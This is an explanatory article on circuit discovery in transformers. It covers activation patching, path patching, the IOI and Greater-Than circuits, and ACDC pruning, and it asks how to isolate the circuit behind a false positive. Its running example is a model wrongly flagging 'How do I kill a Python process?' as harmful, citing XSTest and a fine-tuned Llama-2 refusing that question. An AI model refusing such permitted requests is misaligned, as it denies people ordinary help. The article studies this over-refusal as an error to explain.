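# Pruning a model to the smallest circuit that reproduces a false positive

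## What a false-positive gap is and what it means to reproduce it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside a neural network produce a given output. Much of the work involves looking for circuits, small parts of a network that account for one behaviour. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand. Since 2023 they have also had algorithms that prune connections from the network and check that it still shows the behaviour.

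Most of this work concerns things a model gets right. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, advises that a model should generally perform a task well before anyone analyses how it does so. But one can use the same tools to study mistakes. A convenient kind is the false positive, an input whose correct label is negative but which the model labels positive. For example, a spam filter produces a false positive when it marks a legitimate email from a bank as spam. No published pipeline seems to target false positives specifically, though very little in the general methods requires the model's answer to be correct.

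### The gap

A language model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. To use the model as a two-way classifier, one asks it a question and compares the logits of the two possible answers. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Their prompt contains a film review and two options, "A" for negative and "B" for positive, and they compute the prediction from the logits of those two tokens alone.

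The difference between the two logits is the gap:

g(x) = logit(positive answer) − logit(negative answer)

By definition, the gap is above zero on a false positive. A gap of g means the positive answer is e^g times as probable as the negative one.

Suppose a model has to classify a user's question as harmful ("yes") or harmless ("no"), and the question is "How do I kill a Python process?", a programmer's way of asking how to stop a running program. The model gives "yes" a logit of 6.0 and "no" a logit of 4.0, so the gap is +2.0 and the model wrongly answers "yes". For the matched question "How do I list a Python process?", the logits are 3.0 and 6.0, so the gap is −3.0 and the model correctly answers "no".

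Models do fail in this way, although the numbers here are made up. The prompt comes from *XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), a set of 250 safe prompts that use similar vocabulary to unsafe ones. The harmful counterpart of "kill a Python process" is "kill a person". They attribute such false positives to models being overly sensitive to particular words. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) quotes a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-2-7B declining the Python question as a request for help with illegal or harmful activities. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a preprint on the same problem, also uses a question about killing a Python process as an example. These refusals are in running text, so the yes-or-no classifier simplifies them by reducing the whole refusal to two logits at one position.

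*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two reasons to use logits rather than probabilities. First, subtracting one logit from the other cancels anything that raises both equally, such as a component that only makes "yes" and "no" more likely than other words. Second, the parts of a transformer contribute to logits roughly by addition, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

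### The model as a graph

That additivity comes from the architecture. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, turns each input token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position's vector separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any point as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers.

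Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the consequence as a formula. If y₀ is the embedded input and f_i is the function that layer i computes, then

y_i = f_i(y₀ + y₁ + … + y_{i−1})

Each layer's input contains the output of every earlier component as a separate term. So we can draw the model as a computation graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they have no edges between them.

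GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. That is fewer than 160 components, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges. The total is this high because each head has three separate inputs, and each input has its own edge from every earlier component. The query and key inputs determine which positions the head draws from, and the value input determines what it moves.

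The last edges run to the logits. Since the final stream is a sum, part of the gap can be split by component. If a head's output at the last position is the vector z, and u_yes and u_no are the vectors that convert the stream into the two logits, the head directly adds z · (u_yes − u_no) to the gap. Eshuijs and colleagues use this quantity to study which heads favour which label. It ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step, and any effect a head has through other components. For example, a head in layer 2 might add nothing to the gap directly but still cause the false alarm by changing the input of a head in layer 9, and detecting this requires an intervention.

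### Patching and ablation

The standard intervention is activation patching: overwrite an internal value in one run of the model with its value from another run, and measure the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. With the invented example they look like this:

1. The clean run uses the "kill" question and stores the output of every component. The gap is +2.0.
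2. The corrupted run uses the "list" question. The gap is −3.0.
3. The patched run uses the "list" question again, except that one head's output now comes from the store. Say the gap rises to −1.5.

"Clean" is an awkward word here because it means that the input shows the behaviour under study, which in this case is an error. The patch moved the gap by 1.5 out of a possible 5.0, so the normalised effect of this head is 0.3.

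One can also patch the other way, copying values from the "list" run into the "kill" run to see whether the false alarm goes away. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Copying "kill" values into the "list" run tests whether they are sufficient to produce the alarm, while overwriting them in the "kill" run tests whether they are necessary. Suppose the alarm needs two heads, both of which respond to "kill". Restoring one head's "kill" value in the "list" run does not produce the alarm, because the other head still has its "list" value, but overwriting either head in the "kill" run stops it. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one produces the alarm, and overwriting only one does not stop it.

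Circuit pruning works in the overwriting direction, on nearly the whole graph at once. Replacing the signal on everything outside a proposed circuit is called ablation, and it needs some replacement value:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation puts in the value the component has on a corrupted input, here the "list" question.

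Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, since it has no special meaning inside the network. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), who introduced the pruning algorithm ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling. They cite the argument that both zeros and averages take the model too far from activations that could actually occur. The choice matters because small variations in method can produce significantly different scores, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports.

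Resampling requires the two prompts to have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping a key token for a related one, such as "kill" for "list", instead of the older practice of adding random noise to the token's vector. In their test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the apparent importance of the most prominent MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with token swaps. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, though they call their evidence tentative.

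### What the corrupted prompt decides

A pair of prompts can only reveal components that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the components that respond to which leader is named, but not the ones that make the model answer with the name of a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. Mueller and colleagues even say that the counterfactual input, their term for the corrupted input, largely defines the task.

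For a false positive, the choice of corrupted input is the most consequential one in the set-up. If the corrupted input is "How do I list a Python process?", a benign question that the model correctly clears, then Python, processes and the yes-or-no format all stay fixed. The pruning therefore looks for what triggered the false alarm, which is the route by which "kill" rather than "list" pushes the answer to "yes".

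Suppose we instead compare against "How do I kill a person?" (in practice, the wording would need the same number of tokens). The model also answers "yes" to this prompt, this time correctly, say with a gap of +5.0. Both prompts now contain "kill", so the comparison no longer picks out components that respond only to that word. It isolates the computation that separates the false positive from a true one, which is whatever in "Python process" lowers the gap from 5.0 to 2.0 but not far enough. The first pair is needed to explain why the model flags harmless questions, and the second to find out whether the model detects that they are harmless at all and why that has too little effect.

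The second pair is also harder to measure, because any normalised score divides by the difference between the two gaps. If the harmful question had a gap of 2.1, the divisor would be a tenth of a logit and the score would be mostly noise. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a preprint on how models count letters, handles a similar problem by keeping only pairs whose clean gap is positive and exceeds the corrupted gap by more than 0.5. With a truly harmful corrupted prompt, the corrupted gap may be the larger one, as it is here, so the rule would have to use the absolute difference.

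### The recovered fraction

A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph proposed as the part responsible for a behaviour. To test one, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean input but change what each node receives. If the edge from u to v is in the circuit, v receives u's output from the current run; otherwise it receives u's output from the corrupted run. Including every edge gives the ordinary model on the "kill" question, and including none (the empty circuit) gives the ordinary model on the "list" question.

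These two ends provide a scale. The recovered fraction is

F = (g_circuit − g_empty) / (g_model − g_empty)

where the g's are average gaps over a set of prompts. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than having no circuit, and 1 means that it matches the model's average gap exactly. In the example a circuit with a gap of +1.5 has F = (1.5 + 3.0) / (2.0 + 3.0) = 0.9. Under mean or zero ablation the empty circuit is no longer the "list" run and its gap will be different, which is why Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, a preprint, compute a separate empty baseline for each kind of ablation. As for what counts as good, Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. In GPT-2 small that means roughly 325 to 650 edges.

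F is easy to misread on a false positive. With the invented numbers, the circuit's gap crosses zero at F = 0.6, so a circuit that recovers 55% of the gap still answers "no". A subgraph too damaged to favour either answer has a gap of zero and also scores 0.6, even though it contains nothing specific to the false positive. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this weakness of logit differences and advise looking at each answer's logit separately.

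Values of F above 1 are no better than values below it. They can arise when a circuit leaves out components that work against the model's answer. A circuit with F = 1.2 favors the wrong answer more strongly than the full model does. Averages can also hide individual failures. If the model has a gap of +2.0 on each of two false positives and the circuit gives +5.0 on the first and −1.0 on the second, F is exactly 1 even though the circuit no longer makes the second error.

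### Reproducing the model, mistakes included

Suppose the pruning ends with a subgraph that has a gap of −2.0 on the "kill" question. The subgraph correctly answers "no", so it does better than the full model as a classifier on this question. But it fails to explain the false positive, with F at 0.2, because it no longer produces one.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes how well a circuit performs the task from how closely it replicates the model, which is called faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues found that the literature mixed the two, and they proposed separate scores. One favours components that help performance. The other measures distance from the full model at many circuit sizes, where 0 is best, and they recommend it for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including undesirable behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared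 Task* (2025) describes a circuit-finding competition that used the same two scores. Only the second kind of score is suitable for false positives. Zhang and colleagues apply the faithfulness standard to single answers by comparing the circuit's choice with the model's rather than with the correct label, so a correct answer from the circuit counts as a disagreement if the model was wrong.

The two standards conflict on a false positive, but they mostly agree on prompts that the model answers correctly, where a researcher can be vague about which one is in use.

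The same aim distinguishes this kind of pruning from the more familiar kind, in which engineers remove whole heads or layers and set their outputs to zero so that a network takes less compute to run. Bhaskar and colleagues, who adapt pruning to circuit discovery, leave the model's weights unchanged and fill every removed edge with its value from the corrupted input. Running the resulting circuit on the "kill" question takes more compute than running the original model, because one must first run the complete model on the "list" question to obtain the replacement values. The circuit is smaller only in how much a person has to examine, perhaps a few hundred edges out of 32,491.

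## Circuits found by hand, 2022 and 2023, and the tests they set

The best-known circuit found by hand is in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced it from the output back to the early layers. The circuit became a standard test case for pruning algorithms, and two kinds of component in it make pruning harder.

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names and measured the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. This logit difference has the same form as the false-positive gap, except that a positive value means the right answer. Across 100,000 sentences it averages 3.56, and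 GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher logit in 0.7% of them.

The corrupted input used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no longer a single right answer.

### Path patching

Overwriting a head's output in the ordinary way affects everything after it. This shows that the head matters, but not which later components it acts through. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which measures the direct connection from one head (the sender) to a chosen set of receivers, such as the logits or the query inputs of some later heads. It works as follows:

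1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the three-name sentence, and store every head's output from both.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head held at its stored output, except the sender, which gets its value from the three-name sentence. The other heads cannot react, so the change can reach the receivers only directly or through MLPs. Record the input each receiver would get.
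3. Run the original sentence once more, give the receivers the recorded inputs, and let everything after them compute normally.

The drop in logit difference in the last run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences, measures how important the connection is. One can work backwards from the logits by repeating this with each newly found group of heads as the receivers.

### The 26 heads

In the first pass, with the logits as receiver, three heads had a large positive effect: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (numbered by layer, then head, from zero). At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output, so Wang and colleagues call them name movers. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with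 less than 20% for an average head.

The next question was why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Patching into their queries turned up four S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which draw information from the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to that name. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' values then revealed earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", which they can find because previous-token heads have marked it as following "John".

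| Class | Heads | Role in the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same thing by way of the marked word |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
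| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names once the name movers are gone |

These 26 heads give a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56, when every other head is replaced by its average over the three-name sentences. This percentage does not subtract the score of an empty circuit, so it equals the recovered fraction F only if that score is zero. The circuit also leaves all the MLPs running. Knocking out every MLP after the first makes the logit difference negative, so the heads do not do the task alone.

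Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the route to cause errors deliberately. The S-inhibition heads pass on which name repeats and where it first occurred. When the researchers substituted outputs that reversed the position but kept the name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, and when they reversed both it fell to −3.16. GPT-2 then gave "John" almost as large a lead as it had originally given "Mary".

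Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict errors on natural text. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Inserting "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while the rate was 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. The circuit also doesn't fully explain the errors, because the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary" in these prompts, which the original analysis does not cover.

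### Heads that oppose the answer

The first pass of path patching also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit difference. These negative name movers attend to "Mary" as the name movers do, but they lower its logit instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge, which would limit the loss from confident mistakes.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Copy Suppression*, 2023) later worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. An ablation that kept only this mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. So the head is useful in general but hurts on IOI, where the copied word happens to be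 right.

Such heads complicate pruning because removing them raises the score. With both negative heads removed, the IOI circuit scores 4.07, higher than the full model. A search for components that raise the logit difference will miss them, and a pruning rule that only limits how far the logit difference falls will delete them. On a false positive, a head like this would push towards the correct "no". Deleting it can raise F above 1 and removes the evidence that the model had a correction that was too weak.

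### Heads that take over

To check whether they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out the three they knew of. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the model without these three heads showed that other heads had taken over, and the researchers picked eight of these as backup name movers. They admit that the choice was partly arbitrary, and the eight do not all behave alike. Four resemble name movers, and one writes against the name it attends to.

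Researchers now call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) ruled that out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair across model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Some self-repair comes from the negative heads, which have nothing to suppress when the name movers stop predicting "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on IOI to this.

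Either a name mover or a backup can look dispensable during pruning, because the backup replaces a missing name mover but does little while the name movers work. An algorithm that removes one component at a time could therefore discard either, and the order of removal may determine which survives. For a false positive, the resulting circuit could produce the "yes" through components that the intact model hardly uses.

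In the preprint *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how poorly ordinary importance scores identify backup heads. They ranked GPT-2's heads by several scores and checked how often a documented backup ranked above another head, where 0.5 is chance. The best score computed on the intact model reached 0.665. Their method, which measures how much a head's effect grows once the name movers are removed, reached 0.941. But the analyst has to supply the name movers, so the method can only complete a known circuit, not find one from scratch.

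### Three criteria for a circuit

Because of the backups, Wang and colleagues did not think a matching logit difference was enough, so they proposed three criteria. In the definitions below, D(C) is the average logit difference when only circuit C is intact, M is the full model, and C∖K is the circuit with a set K of its components knocked out.

- **Faithfulness:** |D(M) − D(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |D(C∖K) − D(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
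- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components for which |D(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − D(C∖K)| is large.

Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer, and either is sufficient. A circuit with only the first route is faithful but incomplete, because knocking out that route in both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still answers through the second route. A circuit with both routes is complete, and it also passes minimality because each route is essential when the other is missing.

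The IOI circuit did well on completeness when the researchers chose K at random or knocked out a whole class of heads. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so they also ran a greedy search for the worst cases. The search found sets that, when knocked out, made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, almost the entire original logit difference. One set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, a mixture the researchers could not interpret.

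Minimality is the easier criterion to satisfy because a head needs to have an effect in only one context. Every head passed with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Backup head 9.0 barely passed, changing the score from 0.45 to 0.41 after the name movers and negative heads were removed.

A simpler circuit shows why the second criterion is needed. Wang and colleagues built it from 13 heads, leaving out the negative and backup heads and some weaker members of other classes. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, so anyone looking for the smallest circuit with a matching score would choose the simpler one. Random knockouts showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, although the greedy search found similarly bad cases for both.

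All three formulas compare averages, so like F they can hide individual mistakes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the technique to arbitrary sets of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They preferred to average the absolute difference on each input, so that errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. A large difference on a few inputs can still disappear in the average, and it may mean that the model uses a different mechanism for those inputs. For rare failures, they suggest looking at the maximum difference. GPT-2 is wrong on 0.7% of IOI sentences, so a circuit could fail to reproduce any of those errors with little effect on its average score.

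### A stricter test

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* set out a more demanding test for circuits. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about what each part of the model computes, then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference. If a head supposedly records only whether a name repeats, its output on a sentence with a repeated name can be replaced with its output on any other such sentence. If a part supposedly does not matter, its output can come from any sentence. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should stay the same when all these replacements are made together.

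Variengien, a co-author of the IOI paper, applied a simple version to the IOI circuit. He ran the paths in the circuit on the real sentence and the rest on the same template with random names. With all MLPs allowed on every path, the circuit kept 50% of the logit difference. When he restricted the MLPs and preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, it kept 22%.

Variengien gives two reasons for the fall from 87% to 50%. First, resampling is more destructive than averaging, plausibly because a sampled value can carry a specific wrong name, while an average over many sentences favors no particular name. Second, in the original test a head in the circuit passes its real output to every later head, even along connections that are not in the circuit diagram, whereas causal scrubbing feeds those connections values from the random sentence. The 87% is therefore much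 stronger evidence for the choice of heads than for the diagram of how they connect, which is what an edge-pruning algorithm has to find.

He concluded that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for the task, but that many other paths also matter and nobody can describe them briefly. The results were also very noisy. In the 22% run, the mean logit difference was 0.83 with a standard deviation of 2.13, so the scrubbed model presumably gave the wrong name a higher logit on many sentences that GPT-2 gets right.

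The drop also occurs outside IOI. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer model, and it explained 28% of the heads' effect on the loss. Adding more paths raised this to 49%.

### The Greater-Than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied the second standard case in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. The metric is the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, and the corrupted prompts change the start year's last two digits to 01. They used path patching to find a circuit in which attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. The circuit recovered 89.5% of the model's score. When they corrupted the circuit and left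 the rest of the model intact, the score fell to −36.6%.

This work also comes close to tracing a false positive. On "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer should be a smaller number, but GPT-2 predicts larger ones. According to Hanna and colleagues, it does so with exactly the same circuit it uses when a larger number is correct, so the error comes from a working mechanism that operates in the wrong context. Their checks on such prompts were mostly qualitative, but the case suggests that a circuit for an error need not contain any faulty component, and that a researcher would have to find the condition that activates the circuit.

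### The cost of doing it by hand

For each step back through the IOI circuit, researchers patched heads one at a time over hundreds of sentence pairs, then inspected attention patterns and designed an experiment to test what the new heads did. According to Conmy and colleagues, researchers commonly choose a behaviour and a metric, divide the model into units, and patch repeatedly to remove the unnecessary ones. They then repeat the process with a slightly different dataset or finer units until the explanation satisfies them. Conmy and colleagues call the reliance on manual inspection a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours.

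"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates patching. Of the three steps of finding a circuit, patching needs the least judgement, since it applies the same test to one connection after another. People still had to interpret the components that survived. The paper validated ACDC by rediscovering the hand-built circuits, but it could list only five behaviours with an end-to-end circuit to test against, and two of those belonged to tiny transformers compiled to run a known algorithm.

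## ACDC in 2023: how the pruning works, step by step

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, automates only the last of the three steps into which Conmy and colleagues divide circuit research. For the false alarm about killing a Python process, the steps would be:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric. Here that means collecting harmless questions that the model wrongly flags, pairing each with a matched question that it clears, and deciding how to score a subgraph.
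2. Choose the units of the graph, such as whole attention heads, their separate query, key and value inputs, or single neurons.
3. Patch one edge after another and remove as many as possible.

The first step needs few prompts. Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from a single template for IOI and 100 for Greater-Than.

The second step determines how much detail the circuit can show. If the nodes are whole heads, a researcher learns only that a head matters. Splitting the query, key and value inputs shows whether the word "kill" changes where the head attends or what it copies. Separate nodes for each token position would also distinguish what the head does at "kill" from what it does at the end of the question. But the extra nodes slow the search, so Conmy and colleagues merged the positions in most of their experiments. In one of their test models, a small transformer that completes Python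 documentation, the same head has two functions at two positions, and ACDC's output doesn't separate them.

### The algorithm

Standard ACDC does not use a gap between two logits. It compares the whole output distribution of the subgraph with that of the full model, using the KL divergence:

D(G‖H) = Σₜ p_G(t) · log( p_G(t) / p_H(t) )

Here G is the full model, H is the subgraph, and t runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. ACDC averages it over the prompts. It also needs a threshold τ, the largest worsening it will accept when it removes one edge. The procedure is as follows:

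1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every node's output. Run it on the clean prompts and store the output distributions.
2. Start with H as the full graph. Sort the nodes from output to input, so that each node comes before all the nodes that feed into it.
3. Take the first node and one of the edges that enter it. Remove the edge temporarily by giving the node the sender's stored value from the corrupted run. The sender's other edges are unaffected.
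4. Run the subgraph on the clean prompts. If the KL divergence has risen by less than τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise, put the edge back.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then for each later node in the list until the inputs. The remaining edges are the circuit.

The corrupted values never change, so one stored run serves every test.

ACDC works backwards from the output for the same reason researchers did with path patching. By the time it reaches a node, it has already determined which routes from that node to the output remain. If none remain, nothing that enters the node can affect the output, so an implementation can drop the node's incoming edges without testing them.

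ACDC is a greedy algorithm that goes through the edges once and never reconsiders a decision. An edge that was necessary when tested may become unnecessary after later removals, so the resulting circuit may not be the smallest possible.

### What the threshold limits

Step 4 compares the subgraph with the version just before the removal, so τ limits how much each removal can increase the KL divergence, but not the total increase. On the Python documentation task, a run with τ = 0.005 ended with a KL divergence of 0.33, which is 66 times the threshold.

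This matters for a false positive because many small losses can add up and change the answer. Suppose the gap on the "kill" question is +2.0 and ACDC accepts any removal that lowers it by less than 0.3. Seven removals that each lower the gap by 0.29 would all pass, but together they would bring it to −0.03, and the circuit would answer "no".

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that applies ACDC to five Pythia models, writes the rule as a limit on total divergence. Its formula removes an edge if the divergence after removal is below τ. Under that rule, no circuit could end with a divergence above τ on the prompts used for pruning. The selected thresholds are between 0.00025 and 0.0016, but the circuits have divergences between 0.24 and 0.50, so the code presumably tests the increase in divergence, as the original ACDC does.

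Nobody knows the right τ in advance, so researchers run ACDC at many values and compare the circuits. Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶, kept those for which no other threshold gave a circuit that was both smaller and closer to the model, and then picked one per model. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three. The size of a single ACDC circuit therefore depends largely on τ, so a statement like "the false alarm uses 300 edges" is hard to interpret unless τ is also given.

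Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, used ACDC's framework to study how Google's Gemma 2 2B processes phrases like "a piece of cake". He chose τ by looking at how the number of edges changed with it. At very low thresholds, the number of edges grows exponentially, which he took as a sign that the circuit includes edges that matter only for the particular strings. At high thresholds, it falls in large jumps when an important component drops out. He used values between these ranges, usually 0.004 to 0.008. His metric is a similarity between internal vectors, so those values don't carry over to a metric based on a gap in logits.

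### The order of edges

The sorting in step 2 fixes the order of nodes but not the order of edges into the same node. Conmy and colleagues treat the edge order as a setting. By default, they go from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. On a task that involves induction heads, they got better results by going through the heads in ascending order instead.

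The order of testing can matter when inputs are redundant, as with the backup name movers. If either of two inputs is enough to activate a component, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this an OR gate and argue that greedy pruning recovers only part of it. A partial remedy is to repeat the pruning in different orders. The preprint *LAWFUL* (2026), which prunes components rather than edges, tries eight random orders and keeps the smallest circuit. That circuit depends less on any single order, but it still contains only one input of an OR gate if one is enough.

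### The cost

Each test requires a forward pass over the prompts. Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges, though the exact count depends on conventions. Testing every edge with 50 prompts would take about 1.6 million prompt evaluations for one value of τ.

In practice a run can be much quicker. With whole heads as nodes, ACDC found an IOI circuit in 8 minutes on one Nvidia A100 GPU. On the finer graph, runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. Conmy and colleagues don't expect such large circuits to matter much for interpretation, but they needed them to draw complete curves for their comparisons.

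ACDC needs more compute as the number of edges grows. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) also notes this when explaining why ACDC is compute-intensive on larger models. Makou and colleagues' largest model has only 1.4 billion parameters, but their largest graphs have 80,581 edges. Their whole extraction pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours to produce 75 circuits, which limited how many repetitions and thresholds they could try. They still preferred ACDC to EAP-IG, a faster gradient-based method. In their models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2 to 15%.

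### Pruning by the false-positive gap

To search for the source of a false positive, one can replace the KL divergence in step 4 with the gap. Let g(G) be the model's average gap, g(H) the current subgraph's, and g(H′) the gap after a trial removal. There are two obvious rules:

- (a) The drop rule removes the edge if the gap falls by less than τ: g(H) − g(H′) < τ.
- (b) The matching rule removes the edge if the gap's distance from the model's gap grows by less than τ: |g(H′) − g(G)| − |g(H) − g(G)| < τ.

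Conmy and colleagues discuss general versions of both in an appendix. The general formula for the drop rule there subtracts the two terms in the opposite order from the algorithm itself. Taken literally, it would accept any removal that destroys the behaviour, so anyone who implements the rule from the appendix should check the sign.

To see how the rules differ, suppose four edges lead directly into the logits and the gap is the sum of their contributions. Removing an edge replaces its clean contribution with its corrupted one.

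| Edge | Clean contribution | Corrupted contribution | Effect of removal on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| C | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.6 | 0.3 | −2.3 |

The model's gap is 2.6, which is a false positive, and the empty circuit's gap is 0.3. A and B push towards the wrong "yes". C pushes towards the correct "no", like a weak version of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. D contributes the same on both prompts, so we can't tell from this pair of prompts whether it matters.

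With τ = 0.3 and the edges tested in the order D, C, B, A, ACDC removes D under the drop rule because the gap doesn't change. It also removes C, since this raises the gap to 3.3 and the rule only keeps edges whose removal lowers the gap. Removing B would lower the gap by 0.8 and removing A would lower it by 2.2, so both stay. The circuit is A and B, with a gap of 3.3 and a recovered fraction F of (3.3 − 0.3) / (2.6 − 0.3), or about 1.30. It makes the mistake more confidently than the full model does and omits C, which counteracted the mistake.

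The matching rule also removes D. It keeps C, because removing C would move the gap 0.7 away from the model's, more than the 0.3 allowed. B and A stay too. The resulting circuit has a gap of 2.6 and F = 1.

The matching rule can still produce a misleading circuit at a higher threshold. With τ = 0.75, it removes D and then C, because 0.7 is under the threshold, and the gap becomes 3.3. Removing B lowers the gap to 2.5, which is closer to the model's 2.6, so the rule treats this as an improvement. Only A is left, and this one-edge circuit looks excellent because it recovers about 96% of the gap (F ≈ 0.96). But it omits an edge worth 0.8 logits towards "yes" and one worth 0.7 towards "no", and it scores well only because the errors from dropping them almost cancel.

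The result also depends on the order in which ACDC tests A, B and C. If B comes before C, removing B moves the gap from 2.6 to 1.8, a distance of 0.8, so ACDC keeps B. It then removes C and keeps A. With the same threshold, the circuit is now A and B, and F is 1.30 instead of 0.96.

Conmy and colleagues reported this kind of trouble with real circuits. They found the matching rule unstable because, when the subgraph's score is above the model's, ACDC discards components it would keep if the score were below. In their example, a run on IOI, the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with the 3.55 they give for the IOI circuit. That run maximised the logit difference rather than matching it to the model's, so it shows how far a subgraph can drift but doesn't directly test the matching rule.

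Another rule keeps every edge whose removal changes the gap by τ or more in either direction. In the additive example, whether an edge is kept depends only on its own effect, so neither order nor cancellation matters, and τ = 0.3 keeps A, B and C. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues found this rule much less effective than the KL divergence and worse even than the drop rule. Gomes used it for his idiom circuits to catch components that suppress the figurative meaning. He found some, but they were uncommon and had little effect. In a transformer, an edge's effect depends on which other edges are still present, so the rule may not behave as simply there as it does in the example.

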